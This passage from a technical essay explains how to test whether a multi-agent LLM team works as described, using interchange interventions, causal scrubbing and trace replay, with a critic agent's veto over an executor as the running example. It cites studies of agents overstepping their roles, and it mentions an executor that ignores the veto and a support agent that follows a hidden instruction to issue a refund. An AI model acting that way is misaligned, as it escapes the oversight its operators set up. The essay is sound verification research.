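Several sources are also necessary when components duplicate each other. Suppose three critics judge every plan and the executor follows the majority. The critics always agree on undisturbed runs, so replacing one vote never changes the outcome. A false description in which the executor ignores all three critics would pass every test that replaces only one vote, but replacing two votes at once would expose it. Erik's post gives a more complex example with five components and concludes that any method of this kind should allow several interventions at once.

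The number of possible tests grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues describe a small task with 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Testers have to test only a sample of the combinations for any larger task.

### Deleting a component instead

A simpler experiment is to remove the critic and see whether the team gets worse. Researchers do the same to neural networks by replacing part of the internal state with zeros, an average or random noise. Geiger and colleagues show that such an experiment tests a much less detailed description, whose only variable is whether the part is intact. The experiment can show that a network uses some piece of information, but not how.

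The team's description has no rule for a missing verdict. Suppose the executor waits for the critic to reply, then runs the plan whatever the reply was. Deleting the critic would stop the team on every task, so the critic would look essential, but swapping verdicts would show that their content has no effect. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) similarly notes that when groups of language models exchange messages, deleting messages doesn't by itself show whether the receiver uses what the sender wrote about the particular case.

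Deletion can also make two different parts look alike. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a network that adds four numbers, with one unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On 3, 4, 5, 2 both units hold 7, so deleting either one reduces the output from 14 to 7. Swapping in values from another input distinguishes them. If the source is 1, 1, 5, 2, copying the first unit changes the output to 9, while copying the second leaves it at 14. The paper uses this network to show the same limitation in integrated gradients, which scores each unit's contribution to the output and gives both units a 7.

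### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also swaps values between runs, but it chooses swaps that should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which internal values can be replaced without affecting its behaviour.

In the example team, a tester would take an ordinary task and replace the critic's approval with one from another ordinary task. They would also randomise any input that, according to the description, a component doesn't use. The executor would see a plan from a random task, because it should use only the verdict. The critic would see a random task next to a plan of the right kind. If the description is true, the outcome stays the same. Both faulty teams would fail, because one has an executor that judges the random plan and the other has a critic that judges the random task. With equal numbers of ordinary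 and risky tasks, each would be right only half the time.

This test requires giving the critic and the executor different plans in a single run. Causal scrubbing does this by copying a component for each route from input to output that passes through it, whereas a plain plan swap changes the plan for both agents at once. In this respect causal scrubbing is stricter, and it is good at finding routes that a description leaves out. But according to Erik's post, the copying can make the time for one test grow exponentially with the size of the description, while the time for an interchange intervention grows linearly.

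It is more lenient in other respects. It never computes what the description predicts after a changed verdict, so it doesn't check the description's rules. A description in which every component only stores everything it receives always passes, because there is nothing the tester is allowed to replace. A commenter under the post replied that this restriction isn't fundamental and that nobody had yet written up the extension.

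Causal scrubbing also compares averages, which lets errors cancel. For the team whose executor judges the plan, half the tasks run before scrubbing and half run afterwards, so a tester who compared only that share would notice nothing. Comparing the share of correct outcomes would reveal a drop from 100% to 50%. (In practice, people usually apply the method to a measure of error, which avoids this particular trap.)

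A claim that the critic has a veto is about what happens when the verdict changes, so an interchange intervention tests it more directly.

### First uses on neural networks

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions in a 2020 study of negation. Testing every part of BERT thoroughly was impractical, so they tried random swaps at 36 places in the network and ran the full experiment only at the most promising one.

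The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used a harder task in natural-language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". On the hardest version, BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it compared the sentences phrase by phrase, as a logician might.

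The researchers wrote a separate causal model for each type of phrase, with one intermediate variable for how the matching phrases in the two sentences relate. They then took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location. Instead of reporting interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For nearly every type of phrase, they found sizeable sets in BERT and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. Probes detected information about the object phrases at almost every location tested, but the swaps showed that it was used at only a few of them.

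The result is weaker than it may sound because each causal model had only one intermediate variable, so the study never tested the whole phrase-by-phrase procedure at once. The training data also included labelled pairs of phrases, which gave BERT the intermediate answers. Without these pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* trained BERT on the swaps themselves and reports nearly perfect accuracy and IIA when the variable for one type of phrase is placed at layer 6 or later.

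The 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. A small network learned to do this perfectly. The natural description has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, that record whether its objects match. The researchers swapped both variables using one base input and two source inputs.

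Assigning each variable to its own group of neurons gave a best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.73, and a brute-force search over such groups reached only 0.60. A learned variable alignment, which can use combinations of neurons, reached 1.00. A rival description, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the final step, also gives the right answer to every question, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55.

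As a check, the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the internal layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA from a learned variable alignment therefore needs to be compared with the IIA that the same search reaches on an untrained network.

The same study returned to BERT and the negation task, and found an IIA of 1.00 for a description with two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether one key word implies the other (as "dog" implies "mammal"). But the part of the network that seemed to hold the relation between the words could be split almost completely into two parts, one for each word. The description correctly predicted the effect of the swaps, even though BERT was apparently storing the words themselves rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, a similar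 attempt to split the relation into the identities of the objects failed.

Later work applied learned variable alignments to large language models. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), this made interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

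## Can a team of language-model agents be rerun under intervention?

An agent team may already have sent an email or issued a refund by the time someone wants to rerun it with a different verdict from the critic.

To swap a verdict in such a team, the tester needs a trace that contains everything that affects the rest of the run. The tester must then restore the team to the moment just before the executor reads the verdict, replace the verdict without changing anything else in the executor's input, and rerun every later step.

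The label on a message is also part of the input. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A swapped verdict should therefore appear in the same place and under the same name as the original.

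Rerunning the later steps is expensive, but old recordings are a poor substitute. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had one model start fixing a software bug and another take over partway through. When the handover came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time, and the two runs diverged after only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded actions. A forecast assembled from old recordings was wrong in all five cases where either the forecast or the real run ended in success. These agents worked alone, and the experiment changed the model rather than a message, but a new verdict can make the rest of a recording obsolete in the same way.

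### When the trace is the state

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which rerunning a team is sound. They want to train teams, so they need to know how much each message contributed to the final result. They treat a run as a series of decision points. At each one, an agent reads text assembled from the trace and writes one message.

The trace is the state at a decision point if, for every message a that someone might insert there,

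P(later messages and result | set message to a, recorded trace) = P(later messages and result | set message to a, complete state).

The complete state includes everything that affects what follows, whether or not anyone recorded it. If the condition holds, inserting a message after restoring the trace gives the same probabilities as inserting it after restoring the complete state. The paper's own workflows meet the condition by construction because each prompt is a fixed template filled in with the task and earlier messages. Other systems fall into three cases.

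| Case | What happens on a rerun | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | the tester restores every relevant cause from the trace | the critic looked up a spending limit, and the trace contains the limit it found |
| Resampled | a random component draws again with the same probabilities | a search tool that times out on 5% of calls does so at the same rate |
| Hidden state | something outside the trace affects the result, and nobody restores or redraws it | the executor checks an account balance that has changed since the base run |

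Reruns in the first two cases give unbiased results, though resampling makes them noisier. With hidden state, the results are not guaranteed to be unbiased, and Chen and colleagues assume that a system has hidden state unless someone can show that it belongs in one of the other cases. They recommend that designers record the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, along with memory contents and routing decisions.

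### Causes that the trace leaves out

Comparing restored copies only with each other can miss hidden state that a snapshot left out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from them with a fixed program in place of a language model. They started five copies from each of 24 snapshots, and the five always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. Checking final scores would also have missed the problem, because the score never changed in any of these runs.

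In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When they set the random seed once at the start, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. When they reset the seed before every step, 68 did. Most of this gap came from printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When they compared only the database changes and the verdict, the counts were 66 and 70. Recorded code doesn't react to a changed expiry time, but a live agent reads the printed text and might act differently.

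In one case, two reruns matched on all three checks but still behaved differently afterwards. The agent had logged in many times, and its latest login token was identical to its first in one rerun but not in the other. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked in the rerun where the tokens differed, but the app refused the request where they were identical.

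Researchers can sometimes restore the outside world. Gonuguntla started a fresh copy of the software environment for each branch and repeated the recorded commands. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as in the original run. This works for a self-contained coding task, but it wouldn't undo a sent email. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, likewise warn that a text history is not enough to restore the state after irreversible operations or changes in external services.

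A swap can also make the trace contradict the world. Suppose a tester changes a tool's report from "refund issued" to "refund failed", but the refund is still in the account. An executor that checks the account would face a situation that could never arise in normal use. To measure the event's full effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend going back to before the event or changing the history and the world together. Changing only the report measures the effect of what the agent was told.

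### Experiments on teams of two to ten agents

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, generates several messages that an agent could have written at a decision point. It inserts each one, lets the rest of the team finish several times, and compares the average results. The main alternative is a critic in the sense used in machine learning: a separate model trained to predict how good each message is, without running anything. (It is unrelated to the critic agent in the example team.)

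They compared the two on a chain of two small language models solving maths problems, in which one wrote a plan and the other used it to write the answer. As a reference, they estimated each plan's true value from 16 fresh reruns. C3 ranked the plans using four other reruns of each, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The trained critic reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap. Two independent references of 16 reruns each agreed at 0.73, so four reruns were nearly as good as 16. Both references restored the run in the same way, so their agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but could not have revealed a cause missing from the trace.

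The researchers also tested how noise depends on the size of the team, using six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points. With n alternative messages and B reruns shared equally among them, the noise in each message's estimated advantage over the others has variance

σ²n² ÷ (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the result from one rerun to the next. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, and the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. But the noise can still be large. If a team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, so four messages with four reruns each give a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points.

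Longer chains were even harder to study. The researchers split the reruns of each opening message in half and checked whether the halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for the two-agent chain, 0.15 for five agents and 0.01 for ten. From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubled, while the real differences between messages shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, so it hardly mattered which restatement the others received.

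These experiments show that researchers can rerun text-only teams and measure the effect of one message, but they didn't test whether a team works as its designers describe. C3 compares messages written for the same task, whereas an interchange intervention takes its message from another task. Replacing an approval with a rejection will often have a larger effect than replacing one sensible plan with another, so the effect may take fewer reruns to detect.

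### Why deleting an agent answers a different question

Chen and colleagues also prove that deleting an agent's message doesn't measure what the message contributed. Suppose the executor's prompt always includes the critic's message word for word. Deleting the message leaves a gap where the critic's verdict would be, and the executor never receives a prompt like that in a normal run unless the critic sometimes writes an empty message itself.

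The proof measures the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and 1 when they never overlap. Here the distance is at least 1 minus the probability that the agent would have written the empty message itself. The resulting bias is the team's average result with normal prompts minus its average result with the gap. This bias can be no larger than the distance multiplied by the range of average results across prompts. More reruns make the estimate of the bias more precise but don't reduce the bias itself.

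The bias can be zero, for instance if the executor never uses the message. It is the same for every message the critic might have written at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking. Deletion therefore measures the effect of the critic's presence, while replacing "approve" with "reject" measures the effect of its verdict.

To see how large the bias is in practice, the researchers deleted the first agent's message on 150 maths questions in a three-agent chain. They examined 52 of these questions where the message strongly influenced the final answer and different versions of it led to different success rates. Deletion changed the measured success rate on 49 of the 52. Some rates rose and others fell, so the average change was only 2 percentage points, which on its own would make deletion look nearly harmless. Some of the 49 changes must be sampling noise, because each success rate was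 estimated from a limited number of reruns.

### Randomness

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because they focus mainly on neural networks, which they treat as deterministic. But language-model agents sample their words, so the same swap can produce "halt" on one rerun and "run" on the next.

Suppose the executor runs a plan 70% of the time after an approval and 30% after a rejection. A claim about distributions is that a rejection lowers the chance of running from 70% to 30%. A claim about a single run is that this executor, with the same random draws, would have halted if the critic had rejected the plan. The percentages don't settle the second claim. The verdict might matter on only 40% of runs, with the executor running the plan regardless on 30% and halting regardless on the other 30%. Or it might matter on every run, with the executor obeying the verdict 70%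 of the time and doing the opposite the rest of the time. The distinction disappears for a strict veto, because the executor then halts after every rejection, whatever the random draws.

The definition of abstraction by Rubenstein and colleagues requires matching distributions, which can be too weak a test. Xia and Bareinboim show that swapping two equally likely values may preserve the match without making causal sense. For example, if a critic approves exactly half of all plans, swapping the labels "approve" and "reject" leaves the frequency of each verdict unchanged. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition also links the random factors in the detailed model to those in the simple one.

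Testing the two claims takes different numbers of reruns. If the tester can hold the random draws fixed, one rerun with the new verdict settles the claim about that run. To check the rerun setup, the tester can also rerun with the original verdict, which should reproduce the base run exactly. Testing a description meant to hold for all random draws still requires a sample of them.

Testing a claim about a distribution requires repeated runs with each verdict. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, distinguishing 70% from 30% takes about 20 reruns per verdict, and distinguishing 55% from 45% takes nearly 400. Even if the executor halts on all 30 of 30 reruns, it could still disobey almost one rejection in ten (at 95% confidence). If the claim is only about an average over many tasks, a few reruns per task can be enough.

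Holding the draws fixed is difficult in practice. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely next word, which should remove the randomness. Gonuguntla tested this by having each model continue from the middle of its own run at temperature zero. One model reproduced the rest of the run exactly about half the time, while another diverged on more than 90% of attempts. The two models used different number formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the divergence to how the server batched requests.

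*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured this problem at single words in solutions to maths problems, choosing points where the model was nearly undecided. Two identical batches of requests, with identical seeds, gave different results in 9% to 23% of cases for whether a word helped, hurt or made no difference. Sending the transcript again as text, instead of resuming from the model's saved internal state, added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. The cause was rounding, which depends on how the server groups its calculations. Software that removes this dependence eliminated the disagreement. The errors averaged out to about zero, so averages over many cases are much more reliable than claims about single ones.

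A tester who runs the models can use such software, but a customer of a hosted model may not be able to. Fixing the seed also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the executor receives a different prompt after a swap, so the same random numbers select from different word probabilities.

### Loops

Many teams revise their work in rounds. The planner proposes, the critic objects, and the planner tries again. The simplest approach is to give each round its own variables, such as plan 1, verdict 1, plan 2 and verdict 2. This turns the loop into a chain, and the variables for any round that doesn't happen take the value "unused". Chen and colleagues treat loops this way, and one of their six workflows has two agents that take turns twice.

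To unroll the loop, the designer must also say what a veto means. If a first rejection sends the plan back for revision, setting verdict 1 to "reject" should produce a new plan, which the executor may still run. A tester who expected the executor to halt immediately would wrongly conclude that the critic had no veto. To test whether the executor ever runs a plan that the critic still rejects, the tester would set the final verdict, or every verdict, to "reject".

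The alternative is a causal model with a loop, like the one Geiger and colleagues give for a sorting algorithm. They start with separate variables for each pass through the list, then merge the passes into a model whose stable state is the sorted list. A similar model of an agent team could describe only where the discussion settles.

However, a model with a loop may have several stable states or none. Suppose the critic approves exactly the acceptable plans, and the planner writes an acceptable plan exactly when the critic approves. Then "acceptable, approve" and "unacceptable, reject" are both stable, and the rules don't determine which one the team will reach. If the planner instead wrote an acceptable plan exactly when the critic rejected, there would be no stable state, and a real team would continue until it hit its limit on rounds. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions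 only for models without loops, so a tester who wants to swap individual messages should unroll the loop first.

### Replay tools built to explain failures

Several research groups have built software that reruns agents under intervention, mostly to find out why a run failed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that can change a run in five ways. It can redraw an agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step onward. It then continues the run several times and reports the spread of outcomes.

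Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the last step where a redraw still clearly affects the outcome. If a support agent follows a hidden instruction and decides to issue a refund, the step to blame under this rule is the decision, not the tool call that carries it out.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. For these, Shah scores each step by its Shapley value, which is its average effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example, two equally responsible steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about 0. Shah validated the tool only on artificial causal models with known answers, and its demonstrations use simulated tools.

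*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by single agents. A language model suggests three small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it reran the later steps only on programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, it predicted the outcome. Those 354 repairs are weaker evidence, given how quickly Gonuguntla's reruns departed from the recordings.

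DoVer intervenes on a team of agents by editing a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resuming the run from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed DoVer, Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow and other tools, and found that none reported how often its restored runs matched the originals.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) are more careful about this. Before changing anything, they repeat every recorded action in a simulated online shop and check that each result matches the original exactly. A model given the failed run then chooses one action to replace, and the original agent continues from that point five times. To exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway, they subtract the success rate of a placebo that reinserts the agent's own action. On 62 failures, the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. A test of the critic's veto could use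 the same control by reinserting the original verdict.

However, Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause of the failure. It may also reveal little about whether the team works as described. Suppose a dangerous plan gets past both the critic and the executor. Replacing it with a safe plan would fix the outcome whether the executor obeys the critic or judges plans for itself, so the repair doesn't show which it does.

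These tools also start from failed runs and look for changes that lead to success. A description predicts what happens when successful runs are changed too, and some of the outcomes it predicts are bad, such as the system running a dangerous plan after a forced approval. The same software could test a description if it took the replacement message from a source run instead of using a model's suggested correction.

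## Which parts of the system correspond to the terms of the description?

Before a tester can swap a verdict, someone has to decide which part of the running system corresponds to it. The obvious variable alignment, which matches each role with the agent of that name, can be wrong even when the team has a working veto. It treats whatever the planner writes as the plan and whatever the critic writes as the verdict, but the decision to stop a plan may happen somewhere other than in the critic's message.

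### When the critic's message is not the verdict

In the team whose executor judges the plan for itself, the real veto is inside the executor, so a tester would have to look for it there.

A planner can also discard dangerous plans itself and write safe ones instead, so that the critic receives only acceptable plans and approves them all. No run then contains a rejection for the tester to copy, because the screening happens in the planner's drafts or internal states. The veto may also be split between two agents, with one checking safety and the other checking cost. The variable alignment then has to assign both agents' messages to the verdict.

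Sometimes no agent holds the veto. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), six language-model roles propose what to check and review the evidence, but an ordinary program computes every verdict and no model can award a pass. The verdict is therefore a value in that program's memory, and matching it to the agent whose name fits best would make a true description look false.

Agents also do each other's work. *TeamBench* (2026) compares teams whose roles are set only in their prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforces, for example by controlling who may edit files. Pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, but verifiers in the prompt-only teams rewrote the executor's code 3.6 times as often. A verifier that rewrites the code changes the outcome directly rather than through its verdict.

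### Role overstepping

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this behaviour under the name "role overstepping". By its definition, an agent oversteps if its output includes work assigned to another agent in that agent's role instruction. A code reviewer may criticise the code and suggest changes, but it oversteps if it writes the new code itself.

The researchers measured how often agents overstep their roles in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. They gave a language model, GPT-4o, each agent's output along with all the role instructions and had it label the output as overstepping or not. They also labelled 100 of the outputs themselves without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 96% to 100% of outputs, depending on the role.

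Overstepping was concentrated in a few roles. On 2,000 programming tasks with the model Qwen2.5-7B, ChatDev's chief executive overstepped on 35.7% of tasks, its chief product officer on 31.9%, its code reviewer on 18.5% and its programmer on only 1.4%. In MetaGPT, the product manager and project manager overstepped on 19.2% and 15.7% of tasks, and no other role exceeded 2.1%. A designer could therefore reasonably match the term "code" to the programmer's messages, but would miss the code that the reviewer sometimes adds.

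These models are small by 2026 standards, and the larger ones overstepped less often, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models. But the largest model reported, with 14 billion parameters, still overstepped on 35.8% of tasks.

To reduce overstepping, Yang and colleagues changed the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They ran each role's tasks with and without its role instruction and averaged the difference in activations, which gave a vector v for that role. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping. As the agent wrote each word, they replaced its activations h at one layer with

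h + αpv,

where α sets the overall strength. The push towards the assigned role is therefore stronger when overstepping seems more likely.

On 1,200 new tasks, this reduced the share with any overstepping from 42.67% to 7.75% in ChatDev with Qwen, and from 25.33% to 7.83% in MetaGPT with a Llama model. Adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the prompts only reduced the ChatDev figure to 25.92%. Steering at a constant strength reduced it to 5.92%, but occasionally produced meaningless text and gave lower-quality software than the adjustable version.

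Steering also raised ChatDev's average quality score from 0.76 to 0.84 and cut the time per task from 341 to 211 seconds. Without steering, tasks with overstepping had worse results, but the difficulty of those tasks could have caused both the overstepping and the worse results. The improvement under steering is better evidence that overstepping worsens results, although the added vector may have affected other behaviour too.

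The labels record what an agent wrote, not how that text affected the other agents, so they don't test whether the team works as described. But they do show why an agent's role name is a poor guide to which part of the system corresponds to a variable in the description. In one ChatDev run, the reviewer listed a program's faults and then supplied an updated version. Swapping that message into another run would insert both an objection and a new program, so a change in the outcome could come from either.

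### A message, a field or a direction

A tester who knows which agent makes the decision can still place the variable at different levels of detail. For example, the critic's verdict could be its whole message, one field in the message, or a direction in a model's activations (a weighted combination of the model's internal numbers).

| Place | What a swap can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
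| Whole message | whether the critic's text affects the outcome | which part of the text has the effect |
| Approve-or-reject field | whether the label affects the outcome | the effect of the reasons around the label |
| Direction in activations | a decision that no agent writes down | the effect on other agents, unless the tester reruns them |

Whole messages are the easiest to swap, but they carry details of the source task. A rejection that warns about deleting customer records would be confusing in a run about booking a meeting room, and an executor might halt because of the confusion.

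The verifier in *Dr. MAS* (2026) checks a solution step by step and must end its reply with a tagged field containing either "approve" or "reject". If the controller reads only that field and calls the executor only after an approval, the rest of the reply can't affect whether the executor acts. The controller's code then serves as the value map, and the designer should check how it treats a missing field or an answer such as "approve with changes".

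If the executor reads the whole message, the tester can swap the field and the review separately. Swapping the field can change the action of an executor that follows the field, while only swapping the review can change the action of one that ignores the field and follows the review. These results are deduced from the two rules, not observed by running agents.

| Message | Executor follows the field | Executor follows the review |
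|---|---|---|
| Favourable review, approve | runs | runs |
| Favourable review, reject | halts | runs |
| Unfavourable review, approve | runs | halts |
| Unfavourable review, reject | halts | halts |

Swapping whole messages produces only the top and bottom rows, where the two executors behave the same. They behave differently in the middle rows, but the messages there contradict themselves, and a real critic may never write one. An executor could ask for clarification, which would reveal little about how it treats normal messages.

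Neither kind of text swap can reveal a veto that the executor exercises silently. To detect one, the tester needs access to the model's activations and a way to find the relevant direction in them.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn the variable alignments they reported in 2023. The method searches for a rotation of the activations that gives each variable its own directions.

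1. Choose a layer of the network, and choose how many directions, k, the variable will occupy.
2. Prepare examples that each contain a base input, a source input and the output that the description predicts after the swap.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R. Run the network on both inputs and apply R to the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Replace the first k rotated numbers of the base run with those of the source run, and keep the rest.
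5. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base run, and let the network finish.
6. Compare its output with the prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 over many examples, then fix R and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The search changes only R and leaves the network and the description fixed. When there are several variables, each has its own set of directions and its own source input.

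The small network from earlier, which computes whether two inputs are both true, illustrates steps 3 to 5 with the correct R. On the base input (false, true) its two units hold −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (true, true) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. The rotation R turns these pairs into (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the inputs themselves. Replacing the base pair's first number with the source pair's gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, which is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the description predicts.

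The tester still has to choose the layer and k by hand, and the choice matters. In the BERT experiment on negation, with 256 directions for each variable, IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11. A poor fit at one layer therefore doesn't mean that the description is false. Geiger and colleagues reported these figures on training data, and a tester should also measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search. (With no limit on the transformations allowed, a search of this kind could make almost any description fit.)

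These experiments all used single networks. In the example team, a tester could take the executor's activations just after it reads the plan and search them for a direction that affects whether it outputs "call the tool" or "halt". If swapping the value along that direction between runs reliably changed the executor's choice while the critic's message stayed the same, that would be evidence that the executor makes its own judgement.

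Searching across several agents is harder. Step 6 requires calculating how a tiny change in R would change the output. This is easy for the probabilities of the executor's next words. But when one agent samples a message and another reads it, a tiny change usually leaves the message unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. The tester can instead find the direction from one agent's immediate choice, then rerun the rest of the team to see the direction's full effect.

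Yang and colleagues computed their role vectors from averages rather than finding them through a search of this kind, and they added the vectors rather than swapping in values from another run. Their results still give another reason not to rely on probes, because in the deepest layers of their models the probe could recognise overstepping accurately but steering had little effect.

### Two rejections with different effects

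Once we find the part of the system that corresponds to a variable, we still have to decide which of its states count as which value. Suppose the critic rejects some plans with just "Rejected" and others with "Rejected: this would change the live database, so work on a copy". The executor halts after the first message, but after the second it makes the suggested change and runs the plan. If both messages count as "reject", then setting the verdict to "reject" has no single effect, and the variable is ill-defined.

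Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the requirement that this value map breaks, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Take two complete low-level states, v and v′, that the state map τ converts to the same high-level state. The condition is that

if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ_C(f_C(v, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v′, u))

for every group C of low-level variables and every setting u of the outside factors, such as random draws. Here f_C stands for the rules that determine the variables in C, and τ_C is the value map for that group. In words, states that count as the same must lead to results that count as the same.

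For the two rejections, let v and v′ differ only in the critic's message, and let C contain the executor's action. The states count as the same because both messages are rejections, but one leads to "halt" and the other to "run", so the condition fails. It also fails in the earlier examples of total cholesterol and of an executor that treats the cost mark as advice.

The tester can check a value map by inserting several different rejections into the same base run and comparing the outcomes. If the outcomes differ, the simplest repair is to add a third value for the verdict, in this case "amend", as suggested earlier for complaints about cost.

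The designer could also treat the critic's suggested fix as a new plan, because the executor uses it as one. The critic's message would then contain values for two variables, so the designer would have to split it into separate fields. By Yang and colleagues' definition, this critic hasn't overstepped its role, because it only suggested a change. An agent can therefore stay within its role and still affect the outcome in a way the description omits.

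Xia and Bareinboim propose a third option, which is to keep the merged value and accept that its effect is uncertain. Their method treats "set the verdict to reject" as a random choice among the messages that count as rejections. Each message is chosen with a probability equal to how often it occurs among rejections, given the variable's causes. They dismissed simpler rules as arbitrary, such as always using one of the messages or always taking the lowest possible probability.

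Suppose the plan can be acceptable, dangerous or costly. The critic is usually curt about dangerous plans and usually suggests a fix for costly ones. Whatever the plan, the executor halts after 95% of curt rejections but only 20% of rejections with a fix. With these invented numbers, the method gives the following results.

| Plan | Curt rejections | Rejections with a fix | Chance of halting after "reject" |
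|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80% |
| Costly | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5% |

The outcome now depends on the plan even when the verdict is fixed, although the executor never looks at the plan. This is because the plan affects which kind of rejection the critic writes, and the label "reject" covers every kind. The high-level model therefore needs an extra arrow from the plan to the outcome. Someone who studied only the labels might wrongly conclude that the executor was judging plans itself. They could discover the mistake by holding the critic's exact message fixed, because changing the plan would then have no effect on the outcome.

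Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives correct answers to every causal question about the high-level variables, under their interpretation of an intervention. They also tested the extra arrow on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, summarising each picture only as light or dark. A model without the arrow never learned the right answer, however much data it had, while the error of a model with the arrow fell as the data increased.

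This approach has two drawbacks for checking a veto. The probabilities describe the critic's usual habits, so they don't apply to someone who replaces the critic and writes only curt rejections. In the example, that person would stop 95% of dangerous plans, not 80%. The probabilities are also undefined for cases that never occur. If the critic never rejects an acceptable plan, there is no record of how it would word such a rejection. Forcing a rejection on an ordinary task is one of the main tests of a veto, so this gap matters. Giving the verdict a third value is therefore usually better, provided the designer can tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

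### Changing the verdict and not the tone

A message has properties besides its verdict. If the critic's rejections are longer than its approvals because they give reasons, swapping a rejection for an approval changes both the verdict and the length, so an executor that halted after any long message would pass the test.

The tester can separate the effect of the verdict from the effects of length and tone by changing one at a time. One comparison changes "approve" to "reject" and keeps the length and tone as similar as possible. Another keeps the verdict and makes the message longer, shorter, more polite or more abrupt. If the executor is following the verdict, it should respond only to the first kind of change. Exact control may be impossible, since a polite rejection and a polite approval need different words. But if the executor keeps running after a long approval, the tester can rule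 out length as the reason it stops after a rejection.

The tester and designer should decide beforehand which edits count as changing the verdict. Suppose the tester inserts a polite rejection, the executor runs the plan anyway, and the designer objects that the message was too mild to be a veto. The objection may be fair, but if the designer accepts an edit as a veto only when the executor halts, no result could count against the description.

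Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this problem is built into causal modelling. They imagine a scientist, Sofia, who is sure that A causes B and asks a colleague to set B to 5 as a test. When A also changes, she says he must have intervened on A by mistake, and she accepts that he has done what she asked only once the results match her prediction. Under her rule, any causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment, including a model in which B causes A.

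They also prove that the circularity is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for deciding which intervention an action carries out:

- An action counts as an intervention if it has exactly the effects that the model predicts for that intervention.
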